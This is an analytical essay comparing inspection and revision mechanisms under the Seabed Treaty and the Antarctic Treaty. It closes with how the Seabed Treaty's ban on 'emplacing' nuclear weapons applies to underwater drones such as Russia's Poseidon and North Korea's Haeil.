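The number of sites to watch is growing. In March 2025 China announced plans for a sixth station, at Cox Point in Marie Byrd Land, which no state claims. It would open only in summer, probably from 2027. China would then have six stations in total, three of them seasonal, rather than the six "year-round" stations that the German Marshall Fund expects by the end of 2027.

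Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* reports that at the 2025 Consultative Meeting in Milan, the American delegation complained that China's environmental evaluation for Cox Point did not match those of other parties, and said it wanted to see the work in person. Russia also plans to revive and build facilities in the same region. This coast is unclaimed and rarely visited, which suits scientists who need data from one of the least studied parts of the continent but would also suit a government that wanted few visitors.

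China intends to build a 4,000-metre runway on bare ice in Princess Elizabeth Land, inside the sector that Australia claims. Construction would start in the 2026–27 season and the runway would open in 2029–30. It would take an Airbus A330-200 with up to 30 passengers and 15 tonnes of cargo, according to UA.News' *Australia revives Antarctic logistics agreement with China*. Any runway that can take an airliner can also take many military transport aircraft, as McMurdo's runways do.

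Australia has responded with both suspicion and practical help. The parliamentary committee recommended more frequent inspections of other countries' stations and asked the government to consider using satellite images and drones. For the 2026–27 season, the government also put into effect an agreement with China under which the two countries help each other with flights, ground transport and emergencies in Antarctica. A briefing for the Australian Senate covered both the agreement and China's new runway, and added that Australia expects every party to respect demilitarisation.

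## How states may check one another on the seabed

Article III of the Seabed Treaty lets any party watch an installation from outside and sets out steps for dealing with what it finds. If watching is not enough, a state usually needs the owner's agreement to go further. The treaty gives no right comparable to that of inspectors in Antarctica, who can walk up to a satellite dish and ask the station's staff what it receives.

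### From watching to the Security Council

The 1971 treaty, as reproduced by NTI, gives every party the right to verify "through observations" what other parties do on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, provided that it does not interfere with their activities. The observer needs neither permission nor grounds for suspicion. The right does not apply inside the zone, although some of the ban does. A British delegate said in 1977 that such checks were inappropriate close to another country's coast.

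If observation leaves "reasonable doubts", the doubting state and the responsible state must consult. If doubts remain, the doubting state must notify all the other parties, and the parties concerned must cooperate on any further checks they agree on. These may include inspection, but only of objects that could reasonably be of the forbidden kind. Parties in the region, including the coastal state, and any other party that asks may take part in the consultations and checks. The state that started the checks then sends all parties a report.

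A state that still has serious doubts may refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, said in April 1970 that a party could also go to the Council without consulting first. The UN Charter already allowed that, so the clause mainly restates an existing right.

Article III has a separate rule for an object whose owner cannot be identified by sight. The state that found it must notify the parties in the region and ask them, and any others, whether it is theirs. If a party turns out to be responsible, the two states consult in the usual way. If the owner is still unknown, the finder may carry out further checks, including inspection, and must invite the parties in the region and any others that want to help to take part.

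A state may carry out these checks with its own equipment, with another party's help, or through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN. In every case, the state must respect the freedoms of the high seas and coastal states' rights to the resources of their continental shelves.

### What Canada and its allies won

The first joint American and Soviet draft, of 7 October 1969, allowed a state to verify another's activities if they raised doubts, and to ask another party for help. It also committed the parties to consult and cooperate. The draft did not provide for inspection, notice to other parties, a role for coastal states or recourse to the Security Council. The American delegate, James Leonard, told the Geneva disarmament committee that the right to verify did not give access to installations or require states to disclose lawful activities.

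Canada has one of the world's longest coastlines and a very large continental shelf. At the committee's next meeting its delegate, George Ignatieff, asked what the two powers would accept if a country found a threatening installation on its own shelf. His working paper proposed most of the steps now in Article III. It also went further in three ways:

- Access to an installation would be available as a last resort.
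- States without deep-sea technology could ask for help through the UN Secretary-General.
- Coastal states would receive notice before anyone carried out checks on their shelves.

India's delegate supported the demand for closer checks. He asked how anyone could know what lay on the seabed if a nuclear power could refuse both to disclose it and to let others close enough to find out.

Leonard resisted on 16 October. He wanted to rely on informal consultation rather than the UN, and said a special role for coastal states would restrict free use of the high seas and harm security. The two sponsors then gave way in stages. Their revised draft of 30 October adopted the proposal to involve the Security Council. On 23 April 1970 they presented a version with inspection and the right of coastal states to take part. Leonard said it contained everything in Canada's latest paper except the reference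 to international procedures and the role for the Secretary-General. The final treaty refers to international procedures but gives the Secretary-General no role.

Canada had lowered its demands by November 1969. Nigeria's delegate complained that Canada's paper that month was weaker than its October one, particularly on inspection on the continental shelf. The final text gives states no right of access, and a state can begin observing on another country's shelf without telling that country.

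States that could not reach the deep ocean gained a right to be told about a dispute and to take part in resolving it, but they had less assurance of getting help. According to FAS, a smaller state that suspects a violation can ask another state for assistance, but the other state does not have to agree. In 1970, a government that suspected one superpower would in practice have had to ask the other superpower or one of its close allies.

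### A structure 200 miles off Iceland

Suppose a Canadian research ship, mapping the ocean floor 200 nautical miles (370 km) south of Iceland, finds a large steel structure that is not on any chart. Canada, Iceland and the United States are all parties to the treaty. An American naval vessel visits the structure a week later, so the owner is known.

| Step | What Canada may do | What the United States may do |
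|---|---|---|
| Observation | Return with sonar and cameras, and watch the ships that service the structure | Object only if Canada interferes |
| Consultation | Ask what the structure is for | Decline to give details, though it must consult |
| Notice | Tell all the other parties about its doubts | Reply, but not prevent the notice |
| Further checks | Propose an inspection, with Iceland and others taking part | Refuse to agree, which stops the inspection |
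| Security Council | Refer the matter | Veto any action against itself |

The United States can therefore block an inspection, but Canada could still publish its photographs, and the other parties would know that the United States had refused to let anyone look inside.

Article III sets no deadline for consultation and does not define a satisfactory answer. American diplomats could reply that the structure holds oceanographic instruments and say nothing more. If Canada proposed an inspection, they could argue that the structure was plainly not of the forbidden kind. An outright refusal to discuss any checks would be hard to reconcile with the duty to cooperate, but no official or court is responsible for ruling on it.

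Iceland could join the talks as the nearby coastal state, but it could not veto them or order the Americans to open the structure. It might object that Canada's survey needed Icelandic consent, since the modern law of the sea gives coastal states control over scientific research out to 200 miles. The Seabed Treaty leaves that question open. If the structure had been on Canada's own shelf, Canada might have claimed a right to remove it, as it did for such structures in its 1972 declaration, but Article III gives no one that right.

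If no ship ever visited the structure, Canada would have to ask Iceland, the other parties in the region and perhaps the United States whether they owned it. If they all said no, Canada could inspect it without any owner's agreement. Article III therefore gives Canada more power over an unclaimed object than over one that a government admits to owning. If the structure were American, the United States could prevent the inspection by claiming it, but would then reveal that it had put something there. If it stayed silent, it would risk having foreigners examine its equipment.

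The treaty does not make clear how far an inspection of an unclaimed object may go. The ban on interfering with other parties' activities still applies, so cutting the object open could be unlawful if it later turned out to belong to a party.

Article III would help Canada much less if the structure belonged to France, which has not joined the treaty and so has no duty to consult or cooperate. Canada could still watch from outside under the ordinary freedoms of the sea, protest, or go to the Security Council, where France also has a veto.

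### What Antarctic inspectors have and seabed observers lack

Unlike an Antarctic inspector, a seabed observer has no right to enter anything. The Seabed Treaty also does not require states to give notice of any activity, so an observer has no list of places to visit and must find an installation before checking it.

The Seabed Treaty has no secretariat either, so a government with doubts about an installation would have to contact about 95 parties itself, using membership lists that differ slightly.

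The seabed rules are more generous than the Antarctic ones in two respects. Any party may observe, whereas only Consultative Parties may inspect in Antarctica. A seabed dispute can also go to a body with the power to impose sanctions, while the Antarctic Treaty mentions no such body.

The veto removes most of the value of that last step. All the nuclear-armed parties except India are permanent members of the Security Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on ways of settling it peacefully, but permanent members have rarely done so, and the rule does not apply to votes on sanctions or force. The Council could therefore act against a violation by India, or by an ally that hosted another state's weapons, but not against the states most able to put missiles on the seabed.

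### Why the drafters settled for watching

Leonard gave the fullest explanation for the lack of access in his speech of 16 October 1969. By access he meant going inside installations or opening equipment, not approaching them, which he said the freedom of the high seas already allowed. He argued that forced entry at great depth would be difficult, dangerous and costly, and that the pressure could destroy the installation and kill people. The equipment needed for forced entry was also scarce.

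He thought entry was unnecessary as well, relying on the American argument that other states would notice the construction work. Even if a state finished its installations before anyone noticed, he said, their shape and operation would reveal them. Lord Chalfont, the British minister responsible for disarmament, added that no government would leave nuclear weapons unguarded on the ocean floor. It would need to protect, maintain and communicate with them, and other states could see all of this.

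Experience at sea supported part of this argument. In 1966 the US Navy took about two months to find a hydrogen bomb that had fallen into the Mediterranean off Palomares, Spain, even though a fisherman had seen it hit the water. It lay only a few kilometres from shore and less than 1,000 metres down. By 1974, however, a superpower willing to spend a great deal of money could reach much deeper objects. That year the CIA used a specially built ship to lift part of a sunken Soviet submarine from a depth of about 5 km.

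The American position also protected the US Navy's SOSUS microphones. Leonard did not mention them in that speech, though he referred to security. The practical objections to access were sound in 1969, but the United States would probably have opposed it even without those objections.

The claim that preparations would be easy to spot was weaker. A Swedish delegate pointed out in 1983 that a state could build a missile container in its own territorial waters, tow it out during a crisis and lower it to the seabed. Article III would give other states no right to observe the building work, and the ships would need very little time at the final site.

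### What underwater drones change

The technology for surveying the seabed has improved greatly. A modern survey ship maps the ocean floor with a fan of narrow sound beams. A beam one degree wide covers a patch about 70 metres across at a depth of 4,000 metres, so the map can show a hill but may miss a missile capsule. Autonomous underwater vehicles, uncrewed craft that navigate by themselves, can carry sonar and cameras close to the bottom and detect much smaller objects.

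In 2018 Ocean Infinity, a private company, used up to eight autonomous underwater vehicles to search for the missing Malaysian airliner MH370. They scanned more than 112,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean floor in a little over three months and did not find it. The seabed beyond the 12-mile zone covers roughly 340 million square kilometres. One ship with these vehicles, working at the same pace, would need more than 700 years to scan it all, and a state could move its weapons many times in that period. The same ship could scan a square 20 km on each side in less than a day.

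Underwater drones are therefore much better at checking a suspicious place than at finding one. They would help in the Icelandic example, where the Canadians already know where to look. A government without a deep-sea fleet could also hire a company, which Article III would probably count as using the state's "own means". The Netherlands told the 1977 review conference that it and most other countries there lacked the means to detect a violation and depended on the great powers for information. This is less true now, at least when the location is known.

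Fixed sensors can help states find the place to inspect. Microphones on the seabed can pick up ships and engineering work at long distances, and newer systems can detect vibrations along ordinary fibre-optic cables. But the best military networks belong to a few navies, which seldom publish what they detect.

Photographs may still not show what is inside a sealed container. Water absorbs nearly all of a warhead's gamma radiation within a metre or so, so a detector would have to almost touch the casing to register any. Opening the casing remains dangerous, whether a diver or a robot does it.

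Better drones also give navies more reason to keep others away. A craft that can photograph a weapon can also photograph a listening array, and its motor may disturb the array's recordings. The treaty does not define interference, so the owner of an array could object to a close approach that the observer considered harmless. Depth and cost are now much weaker reasons for refusing inspection than they were in 1969, but submarine secrecy is at least as strong a reason as before.

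### A procedure without a known case

No party is known to have used paragraphs 2 to 5 of Article III, which cover consultation, unidentified objects, referral to the Security Council and help from other states. The first review conference, in Geneva in 1977, noted in its final declaration that no party had found it necessary to invoke them. That statement does not cover paragraph 1, on observation. Navies may well have watched one another's seabed activities throughout, and nobody has to report doing so.

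Delegates took different views of the seabed treaty's checking procedure. The United Nations' *Compte rendu analytique de la septième séance* (1977), the French summary record of one meeting, reports Mongolia's argument that the checking machinery was not needed because every party had kept its main promises. Italy thought it risky to alter a system that had caused no complaints. Switzerland regretted the lack of a neutral way to settle disputes and wanted at least an independent commission of inquiry. The American delegate, Leon Sloss, accepted that the procedure's effectiveness had not been tested in practice.

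The conference adopted the declaration without objection on 1 July. Japan, which had proposed stronger checking procedures, joined the consensus but regretted that the text did not fully reflect its ideas, according to the United Nations' *Compte rendu analytique de la onzième séance* (1977).

The lack of complaints is consistent with full compliance, but most of the governments that reported none could not have detected a breach. Some governments may also have had doubts and raised them privately without citing Article III, which is close to how Leonard had hoped the system would work.

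There is less evidence after the 1980s. According to FAS, the second review conference, in 1983, judged the treaty effective, and the third, in 1989, confirmed the earlier results. NTI reports that the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating body, informally discussed holding a fourth in 1992 and saw no need for one. Since then, the parties have had no regular occasion to declare whether anyone has used the procedure. There is no public record of a party invoking it, even over the seabed missile that Russia has reportedly developed.

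## The meetings that keep each treaty up to date

Both treaties include ways to revise their rules as conditions change. Under the Seabed Treaty, review conferences let the parties judge whether the treaty is working and whether new technology has made it outdated. They last held one in September 1989. The Antarctic Treaty's 29 Consultative Parties adopt rules at the Consultative Meeting, which now takes place every year, though any one of them can block a rule.

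### What the Seabed Treaty promises

In Article V of the Seabed Treaty, the parties promise to keep negotiating in good faith on further measures against an arms race on the ocean floor. Most delegations in Geneva, including the Soviet one, had wanted a wider ban and treated the nuclear ban as a first step. But the article sets no deadline and does not specify where the talks should happen or what they should cover. The talks have produced no further restrictions in the 55 years since the treaty was signed.

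Article VII of the seabed treaty required a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty took effect, to review how it was working and take account of "any relevant technological developments". Only this first conference was compulsory, since the parties attending would decide by majority whether and when to hold another.

Amending the text is fairly easy on paper. Under Article VI, any party can propose an amendment, and no government has a veto. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but it binds only those that do. If a majority banned military microphones on the seabed, for example, the ban would not bind the United States unless it accepted.

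### Three conferences and one recurring complaint

The first conference met from 20 June to 1 July 1977 and concluded that the treaty had been effective. The Dutch delegate, however, was disappointed that the conference had received no information on new technology. He found it hard to believe that there was nothing to report, because that would mean nobody was doing any military work on the seabed. He said the parties might well decide that further limits were unnecessary or impractical, but they should look at the evidence first. Romania's delegate blamed a gap in the treaty, which requires the conference to consider new technology under Article VII but makes no one responsible for collecting and sharing the information.

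The second conference took place from 12 to 23 September 1983, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Second review conference of the parties to the sea-bed treaty* (1983). The three depositary governments told it that no technological development had affected the treaty. Several delegations disagreed, and Sweden gave the fullest reply. It said underwater bases could resupply submarines with weapons and food, letting them stay longer in one area. Oil companies were installing seabed equipment in dry chambers kept at normal air pressure, and armed forces could adapt the same engineering. Sweden also expected small remote-controlled craft to lead to mobile weapons that could lie on the bottom for a long time before someone activated them. Some of the underwater drones that navies are now developing are fairly similar.

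The conference responded by inviting the UN Secretary-General to collect information from "officially available sources" and publish it in the UN's disarmament yearbook. This was a small step, because the governments that knew most about seabed technology could still decide what to make officially available.

The third conference met from 19 to 28 September 1989. In the final declaration, the parties found that all of them had kept the ban, and they made one commitment that went beyond the treaty. According to the United Nations' *General and Complete Disarmament* (1989), a draft resolution welcoming the outcome, they confirmed that they had not put weapons of mass destruction on the seabed outside the treaty's area of application and did not intend to. That area can only be the coastal zone, where the ban does not bind the coastal state. The parties with nuclear weapons had in effect promised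 not to use their exemption. The promise is political, so a government could abandon it without breaking the treaty, but it covers a gap in the 1971 text.

The United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 15 December 1989. It asked the Secretary-General to report on relevant technology, including dual-use technology, by 1992 and every three years after that until a fourth conference met. This finally dealt with the Dutch and Romanian complaint of 1977.

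Interest in changing the treaty was already falling. According to UNODA's list of papers from the three conferences, ten delegations submitted their own written proposals in 1977, eight in 1983, and only two, Sweden and Turkey, in 1989. The count is rough because delegates also made suggestions in meetings, but the drop is large.

### A plan for the third conference

A study written in the mid-1980s to prepare for the third conference argued that the parties needed to do much more, mainly because the law of the sea had changed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets coastal states claim a continental shelf of up to 350 nautical miles (about 650 km), and sometimes more. It calls the seabed beyond the shelf the Area, puts it under an International Seabed Authority and reserves it for "exclusively peaceful purposes". The Seabed Treaty still measured its boundary by the 1958 convention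 that the new one was replacing.

The study proposed changes under five headings:

- **Boundary.** Refer to the 12-mile territorial sea of the 1982 convention, and make special arrangements for states made up of islands. Such states may now draw their baselines around the whole group, which could take large stretches of seabed out of the treaty's reach.
- **Scope.** Add an article banning all military use of the Area.
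- **Checking.** Leave each coastal state to police its own territorial sea, give regional bodies the job on the continental shelf, and let the Seabed Authority inspect the Area.
- **Technology.** Have the UN survey deep-sea equipment, military and civilian, and send the results to governments about three months before each conference.
- **Disputes.** Send disagreements about checking to the new International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Brazil had asked for a dispute procedure in 1969 without success.

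The argument for using the Seabed Authority was partly about cost. An organisation that supervises deep-sea mining needs the same sonar and cameras as one looking for hidden weapons, so paying for both would be wasteful. The convention limits the Authority's inspectors to mining installations, but according to the study, deleting a few words would remove that limit.

That plan had little chance of success. The United States had refused to sign the 1982 convention because it objected to the mining rules. In Geneva in 1969 and 1970, it had worked to keep foreign inspectors away from its microphones, and it was unlikely to admit them on behalf of an organisation it rejected. The Authority also did not exist until 1994. The study treated the proposals on checking and disputes as long-term ideas, and only the boundary and the technology surveys as ready for the third conference.

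Some delegates had raised the same issue in 1983. Colombia wanted the treaty to recognise the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and Greece suggested a special committee to compare the treaty with the 1982 convention before the next conference. The final declaration that year only affirmed that nothing in the convention affected the parties' rights and duties under the Seabed Treaty. The 1989 resolution included only one of the study's five proposals, the technology reports, and the Secretary-General still had to rely on official sources and whatever the parties chose to send him, despite the warning in the study that such a limit could defeat the purpose.

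### Why there was no fourth conference

The 1989 conference agreed that the next one would meet in Geneva no earlier than 1996, but it did not set a date. The General Assembly had also asked the Conference on Disarmament to take up further seabed measures promptly and report in 1992, but that body saw no need for a fourth conference. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1992) on the subject was five pages long and passed on replies from governments.

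By then the Soviet Union had broken up and the naval rivalry that worried delegates in 1977 had faded, which probably explains much of the loss of interest. The treaty's design also contributed, because it provided no secretariat to schedule a conference. The states that had asked for better information in 1977 and 1983 had no complaint of a violation to bring, and the three depositaries had little reason to press for a meeting at which other governments would ask about their equipment on the ocean floor.

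The reports continued after the conferences they were meant to serve had stopped. A United Nations document prepared for the General Assembly's 53rd session shows that the Secretary-General was still responding to the 1989 request in 1998. No fourth conference has been held, and there is no sign that any government has publicly asked for one in recent years, although ten parties acting together could do so.

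### How the Antarctic parties add rules

The Consultative Meeting first convened in Canberra in July 1961. Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty lists the subjects on which the meeting may recommend rules. The first is the use of Antarctica for peaceful purposes only, and inspection is also listed. The meeting could therefore define a "measure of a military nature" or set conditions for satellite dishes without changing the treaty text, but it has never done either.

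The meeting produces Resolutions, which are advice; Decisions, which deal with the meeting's own business; and Measures, which are meant to be legally binding. No Consultative Party may object to a Measure at the meeting, and every government that was entitled to take part must then approve it at home, which can take years. The process is faster for management plans for protected areas, which take effect after 90 days unless a government objects.

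Governments have also added whole agreements to the original treaty, of which the most important is the environmental protocol. In 1988, after six years of talks, the Consultative Parties agreed on a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica. The following year, Australia and France decided that they wanted no mining at all and refused to ratify the convention, which was enough to stop it from taking effect. In 1991 the parties signed the protocol, which bans mining and requires governments to assess the environmental effects of what they plan to do. The consensus rule thus helped to produce a stricter agreement than most governments had been ready to accept.

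The protocol is good evidence that the system can grow, though nobody was mining in Antarctica in 1991 and no country had to give up equipment that its armed forces valued. It did not take effect until 1998 because every Consultative Party had to ratify it first. In 2005 the parties adopted a further addition, Annex VI, which would make operators pay if they fail to deal with an environmental emergency they have caused. It is still not in force, and Japan urged the remaining governments to approve it at the opening of the 2026 meeting.

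Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty provides for a more drastic kind of revision. Since June 1991, any Consultative Party has been able to call a conference of all the parties to review the treaty. A majority there, including a majority of the Consultative Parties, could propose amendments, but every Consultative Party would have to ratify them. If an amendment had not taken effect within two years, any party could give notice that it was leaving. No state has ever asked for such a conference. The withdrawal clause is one likely reason, because a failed amendment would give a dissatisfied government a lawful way out. A conference would also invite argument over the frozen territorial claims, which both the claimant states and their rivals have benefited from leaving alone.

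### Hiroshima, May 2026

Delegates from 44 countries met in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026, and the best-known item on their agenda was the emperor penguin. The sea ice where the penguins breed is breaking up earlier in the year, and in April the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, classed them as endangered. An overwhelming majority of the parties wanted to make the penguin a specially protected species. The meeting's chair, Hideki Uyama, told reporters that China "strongly opposed" this and that Russia sided with China, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). China accepted that the penguins were at risk but called the new status premature. The meeting settled for more monitoring and further discussion.

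Canada, Belarus and Turkey applied to become Consultative Parties, but none succeeded. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that China and Russia have blocked Canada, that Ukraine has blocked Belarus, and that both applications have stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These refusals directly affect arms control because only Consultative Parties may appoint inspectors. Canada and Turkey are both NATO members, and admitting either would have added a government that might inspect Russian or Chinese stations. There is no evidence that this motivated the refusals.

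The war also came up directly. Ukraine's delegation demanded the release of a Ukrainian scientist it said Russia was detaining, and Russia disputed the claim, according to Jiji Press' *La Conférence internationale sur l’Antarctique s’achève sur de nombreux désaccords*. Uyama admitted that it was hard to claim geopolitical tension had played no part in the talks.

The meeting did create two protected areas and revise the plans for thirteen others. It also kept working on a framework for tourism, which brought almost 120,000 visitors to Antarctica in the 2024–25 season. Delegates discussed quotas, entry fees and limits on where and when tourists may go, but adopted none of them.

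One of the adopted texts, which news coverage described as a transparency resolution, urges governments to make fuller use of the shared database in which they declare their stations and expeditions. The resolution is advisory, but it was the outcome most relevant to the military ban, since failure to give notice of military personnel is among the most common lapses. The communiqué from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also reaffirms the principle of peaceful use, but it lists no decision on satellite equipment or any other dual-use technology.

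### What outsiders can learn

The resolution will help governments more than the public, who cannot watch the Consultative Meeting. About 500 people attend the sessions, including diplomats, scientists, tourism officials and a single environmental coalition (Daily Maverick, 2025). Rule 8 of the meeting's procedure requires the opening plenary session to be public, but hosts have sometimes streamed only 20 or 30 minutes of ceremonial speeches and kept the other two hours or so private. Before the Hiroshima meeting, the organisers refused a request from Kobe University's polar law centre to observe part of the opening.

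South Africa said it supported Rule 8 but noted that the parties have no agreed definition of "public". Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance in New Zealand, thought the dictionary definition would do. Daily Maverick has a stake in the dispute, because the organisers did not act on its application for press accreditation, but the wording of the rule is hard to reconcile with closed meetings.

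Delegates have reasons to meet in private. Governments can compromise more easily when nobody at home is watching, and the 1959 dispute over nuclear explosions became harder to settle once the Argentine Congress had taken a public position. But secrecy also delays news that people outside the meeting could act on. At the 2025 meeting in Milan, several parties warned about the region's largest catch in decades of krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat. China and Russia had blocked the renewal of a rule that spread the catch out. The public learned of the record catch only at the end of July, through a leak to the Associated Press, and the fishery closed early a few days later.

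The official minutes record that "several parties expressed concern" about the krill catch. Wording like this hides who spoke and who disagreed. In the past, the minutes also came out only after some months, once the Consultative Parties had checked them. In 2025 Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed opening up the meetings in stages, and the Hiroshima minutes came out less than a month after the meeting closed. In *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, Walters (2026) thinks this may be the fastest publication yet. Faster publication helps journalists and researchers, but minutes that leave out names still won't show which government blocked a decision. Readers know which government did so on the penguins because Uyama told a news conference.

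### A dormant treaty and a deadlocked one

| | Seabed Treaty | Antarctic Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Last meeting of the parties | September 1989 | May 2026 |
| Next meeting | None planned | Incheon, South Korea, 17–27 May 2027 |
| Support needed to amend the treaty | A majority of the parties | All 29 Consultative Parties |
| Whom an amendment binds | Only the states that accept it | In the end all parties, since those that do not ratify cease to be members |
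| Rules added since signing | None | Many, including the 1991 protocol |

The Antarctic arrangement is the better of the two, even after a meeting as disappointing as Hiroshima. A government that objects to something at another country's station can raise it with that country's delegates within a year, in front of all the others. The United States did this in 2025 when it criticised China's plans for a new station. China and Russia still attend, submit papers and accept other states' inspection reports. The parties to the Seabed Treaty have not held a comparable meeting for 37 years, and most of the diplomats who attended the last one have probably retired.

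Consensus also protects the military ban. Russia and China can stop the meeting from tightening the rules, but they cannot loosen them, because any other Consultative Party could refuse. Deadlock therefore does the most harm where new rules are needed, as with the penguins and tourism. It does much less harm to the military ban, which is broad enough to cover weapons that nobody had thought of in 1959. Dual-use equipment is the exception, because the treaty does not settle when a satellite dish becomes a military measure, and a meeting that needs China, Russia and the United States to agree is unlikely to settle it soon.

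The Seabed Treaty's ban is narrow and depends on the word "emplace", so new technology can get round it more easily, but its parties have no regular meeting at which to discuss whether that has happened. A worried government would need nine others to join it in asking for a conference. The conference could not force Russia or any other party to accept its reading of the treaty, but it could ask the Russian delegation to explain in public what Russia's new seabed weapons are for and whether Russia considers them lawful. No conference has had the chance to do that since the Soviet Union dissolved.

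## Nuclear-armed underwater drones and the word “emplace”

If the parties to the Seabed Treaty met again, they would probably ask Russia about Poseidon first. Poseidon is an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, powered by a small nuclear reactor and released from a submarine. North Korea has a smaller drone called Haeil, which it describes as nuclear-armed. Both would travel to a target through the water as torpedoes do, and the treaty has never restricted nuclear torpedoes. The legal difficulty arises if one stops and waits on the ocean floor, where parties may not "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons. The treaty defines neither word.

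### What Moscow and Pyongyang have announced

Poseidon became public in November 2015, when Russian television showed a diagram of it while covering a defence meeting. The leak was probably deliberate. According to The Strategist's *Russian nuclear torpedoes* (2015), the text on the diagram described radioactive contamination that would stop military and economic activity on an enemy coast for a long time. President Vladimir Putin officially presented the drone in March 2018, along with several other new weapons, as an answer to American missile defences.

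On 29 October 2025 Putin announced a successful test in which, he said, a submarine released a Poseidon and the drone's reactor powered it for a time. Three days later a shipyard in Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, launched Khabarovsk, the first submarine Russia had designated as a carrier for the drone. Khabarovsk has been at sea since August 2026. In July 2026 the head of the Russian navy said that a carrier was already in service. He most likely meant Belgorod, a submarine of an older design that Russia modified to carry the drone and delivered to the navy in 2022.

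Foreign analysts can confirm the submarines from satellite images, but they cannot easily check how long the reactor ran or whether the drone has a working warhead. Russian announcements also tend to be premature. Sarmat, a land-based missile presented in the same 2018 speech, was due to enter service that year, but *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that its test flight in May 2026 was the first known success since April 2022. A carrier in service therefore does not prove that Poseidon is ready for use.

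North Korean state media said in March 2023 that its Haeil drone had cruised underwater for more than 59 hours and then set off a test warhead. South Korea's armed forces thought the claim was probably exaggerated or invented. North Korea displayed the drone at a parade in Pyongyang that July.

### Outside estimates

The Poseidon figures below come from Lemmer's *Poseidon* (2022), a briefing for the Hertie School in Berlin. The Haeil figures come from *Nuclear Torpedo Drones and Their Legality in War* (2023) by Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who teaches the law of armed conflict at the US Naval War College.

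| | Poseidon | Haeil |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 25 m | About 16 m |
| Power | Small nuclear reactor | Probably a diesel engine and batteries |
| Speed | About 70 knots (130 km/h) | About 4.6 knots (8.5 km/h) |
| Range | Practically unlimited | About 1,000 km |
| Greatest depth | About 1,000 m | 80 to 90 m |
| Warhead | Probably 2 megatons; a conventional one is possible | Nuclear or conventional |
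| Launch | From a specially built or modified submarine | From the shore, a floating platform or a modified ship |

Other estimates put Poseidon's length at about 20 metres. Published figures for its warhead differ far more. Two megatons, equivalent to two million tonnes of TNT, is more than 100 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and Pedrozo gives an upper limit of 100 megatons. The higher figures call for some caution. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on Russian weapons often repeat one another's claims, and that much of the information comes from the American military, which tends to favour worst-case estimates.

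Poseidon is fast for an underwater craft but very slow for a nuclear weapon. A voyage of 7,500 km, roughly the distance from the Barents Sea to New York, would take about two and a half days at 70 knots, and the drone would probably have to travel more slowly to avoid making noise. A missile covers a similar distance in about 40 minutes. A Poseidon already lying 100 km off the American coast could reach it within an hour.

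Some Russian commentators claim that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean until an order came. Putin's public descriptions have stressed speed, depth and range, and no published test has demonstrated a long wait. Lemmer does not settle whether Poseidon is a single-use torpedo or a craft that could roam the oceans for months. He also reports rumours of a version, sometimes called Skif, that would launch from the seabed. Other reports use that name for a seabed missile.

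A waiting drone would need a way to receive its order. Ordinary radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. Extremely low frequency signals can reach a few hundred metres down but carry only very short messages. The drone could instead float an antenna towards the surface, listen for a sound signal or connect by cable to a receiver on the ocean floor. The method matters legally because a drone wired to the seabed looks much more like an installation.

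### What "emplace" meant in 1969

Lawyers interpret a treaty by starting with the ordinary meaning of its words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, they may consult the negotiating record. Governments codified this method in a 1969 convention on the law of treaties.

Emplanting something on the seabed means fixing it in the ground, while emplacing it means setting it in position, as an army emplaces a gun. The gun can be moved later, so an object need not be permanently in place to count as emplaced, but someone must have put it there to stay for a while. The title of the Russian text, which has the same legal force as the English, uses *razmeshchenie*, an ordinary word for placing or stationing that fits a parked drone slightly better than "emplacement" does.

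On 7 October 1969 Leonard, the American delegate in Geneva, said that the joint US-Soviet draft would ban nuclear mines anchored to the seabed or emplaced on it. He also said that the parties should treat submarines, and other vehicles able to navigate in the water above the seabed, like any other ships. A submarine would therefore not break the treaty by anchoring to the bottom or resting on it.

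Leonard's reason was that the treaty concerned uses of the seabed. His reading also protected the missile submarines that both sponsors relied on. Time's *Armaments Hands Beneath the Sea* interpreted the draft the same way, reporting that it would leave missile submarines alone and ban "fixed installations", which the magazine took to include nuclear mines.

Two weeks later the British minister, Lord Chalfont, asked about so-called "creepy-crawlies", vehicles that carry nuclear weapons and can move only in contact with the ocean floor. Brazil's delegate also asked whether the ban covered barges that would crawl along the bottom. The final treaty does not mention such vehicles. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its hearing on the treaty on 27 January 1972, and the United States then ratified it unchanged. The best evidence of how the treaty applies to such vehicles is therefore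 in the Geneva speeches.

Leonard's rule suggests an answer to Chalfont, since a machine that can only crawl cannot navigate in the water above the seabed, so it gets no exemption. But Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation earlier in 1969, had argued that limits on crawling vehicles would interfere with freedom of navigation. Some lawyers in the early 1980s still thought that the ban did not cover crawlers because they were mobile.

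### Five things a drone might do

The table shows how this reading applies to a nuclear-armed drone that belongs to a party to the Seabed Treaty, such as Russia, and operates beyond the 12-mile zone.

| What the drone does | Under the Seabed Treaty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs through open water | Lawful | The ban covers the seabed and not the water above it |
| Drifts in wait | Lawful if it floats free | Nothing connects it to the seabed |
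| Rests on the bottom until a signal comes | Disputed | It resembles both a resting submarine and a nuclear mine |
| Sits docked in a seabed container | Unlawful | The container is a facility for storing or launching nuclear weapons |
| Crawls along the floor | Probably unlawful if it cannot swim; disputed if it can | Leonard's exemption covers only vehicles that can navigate above the seabed |

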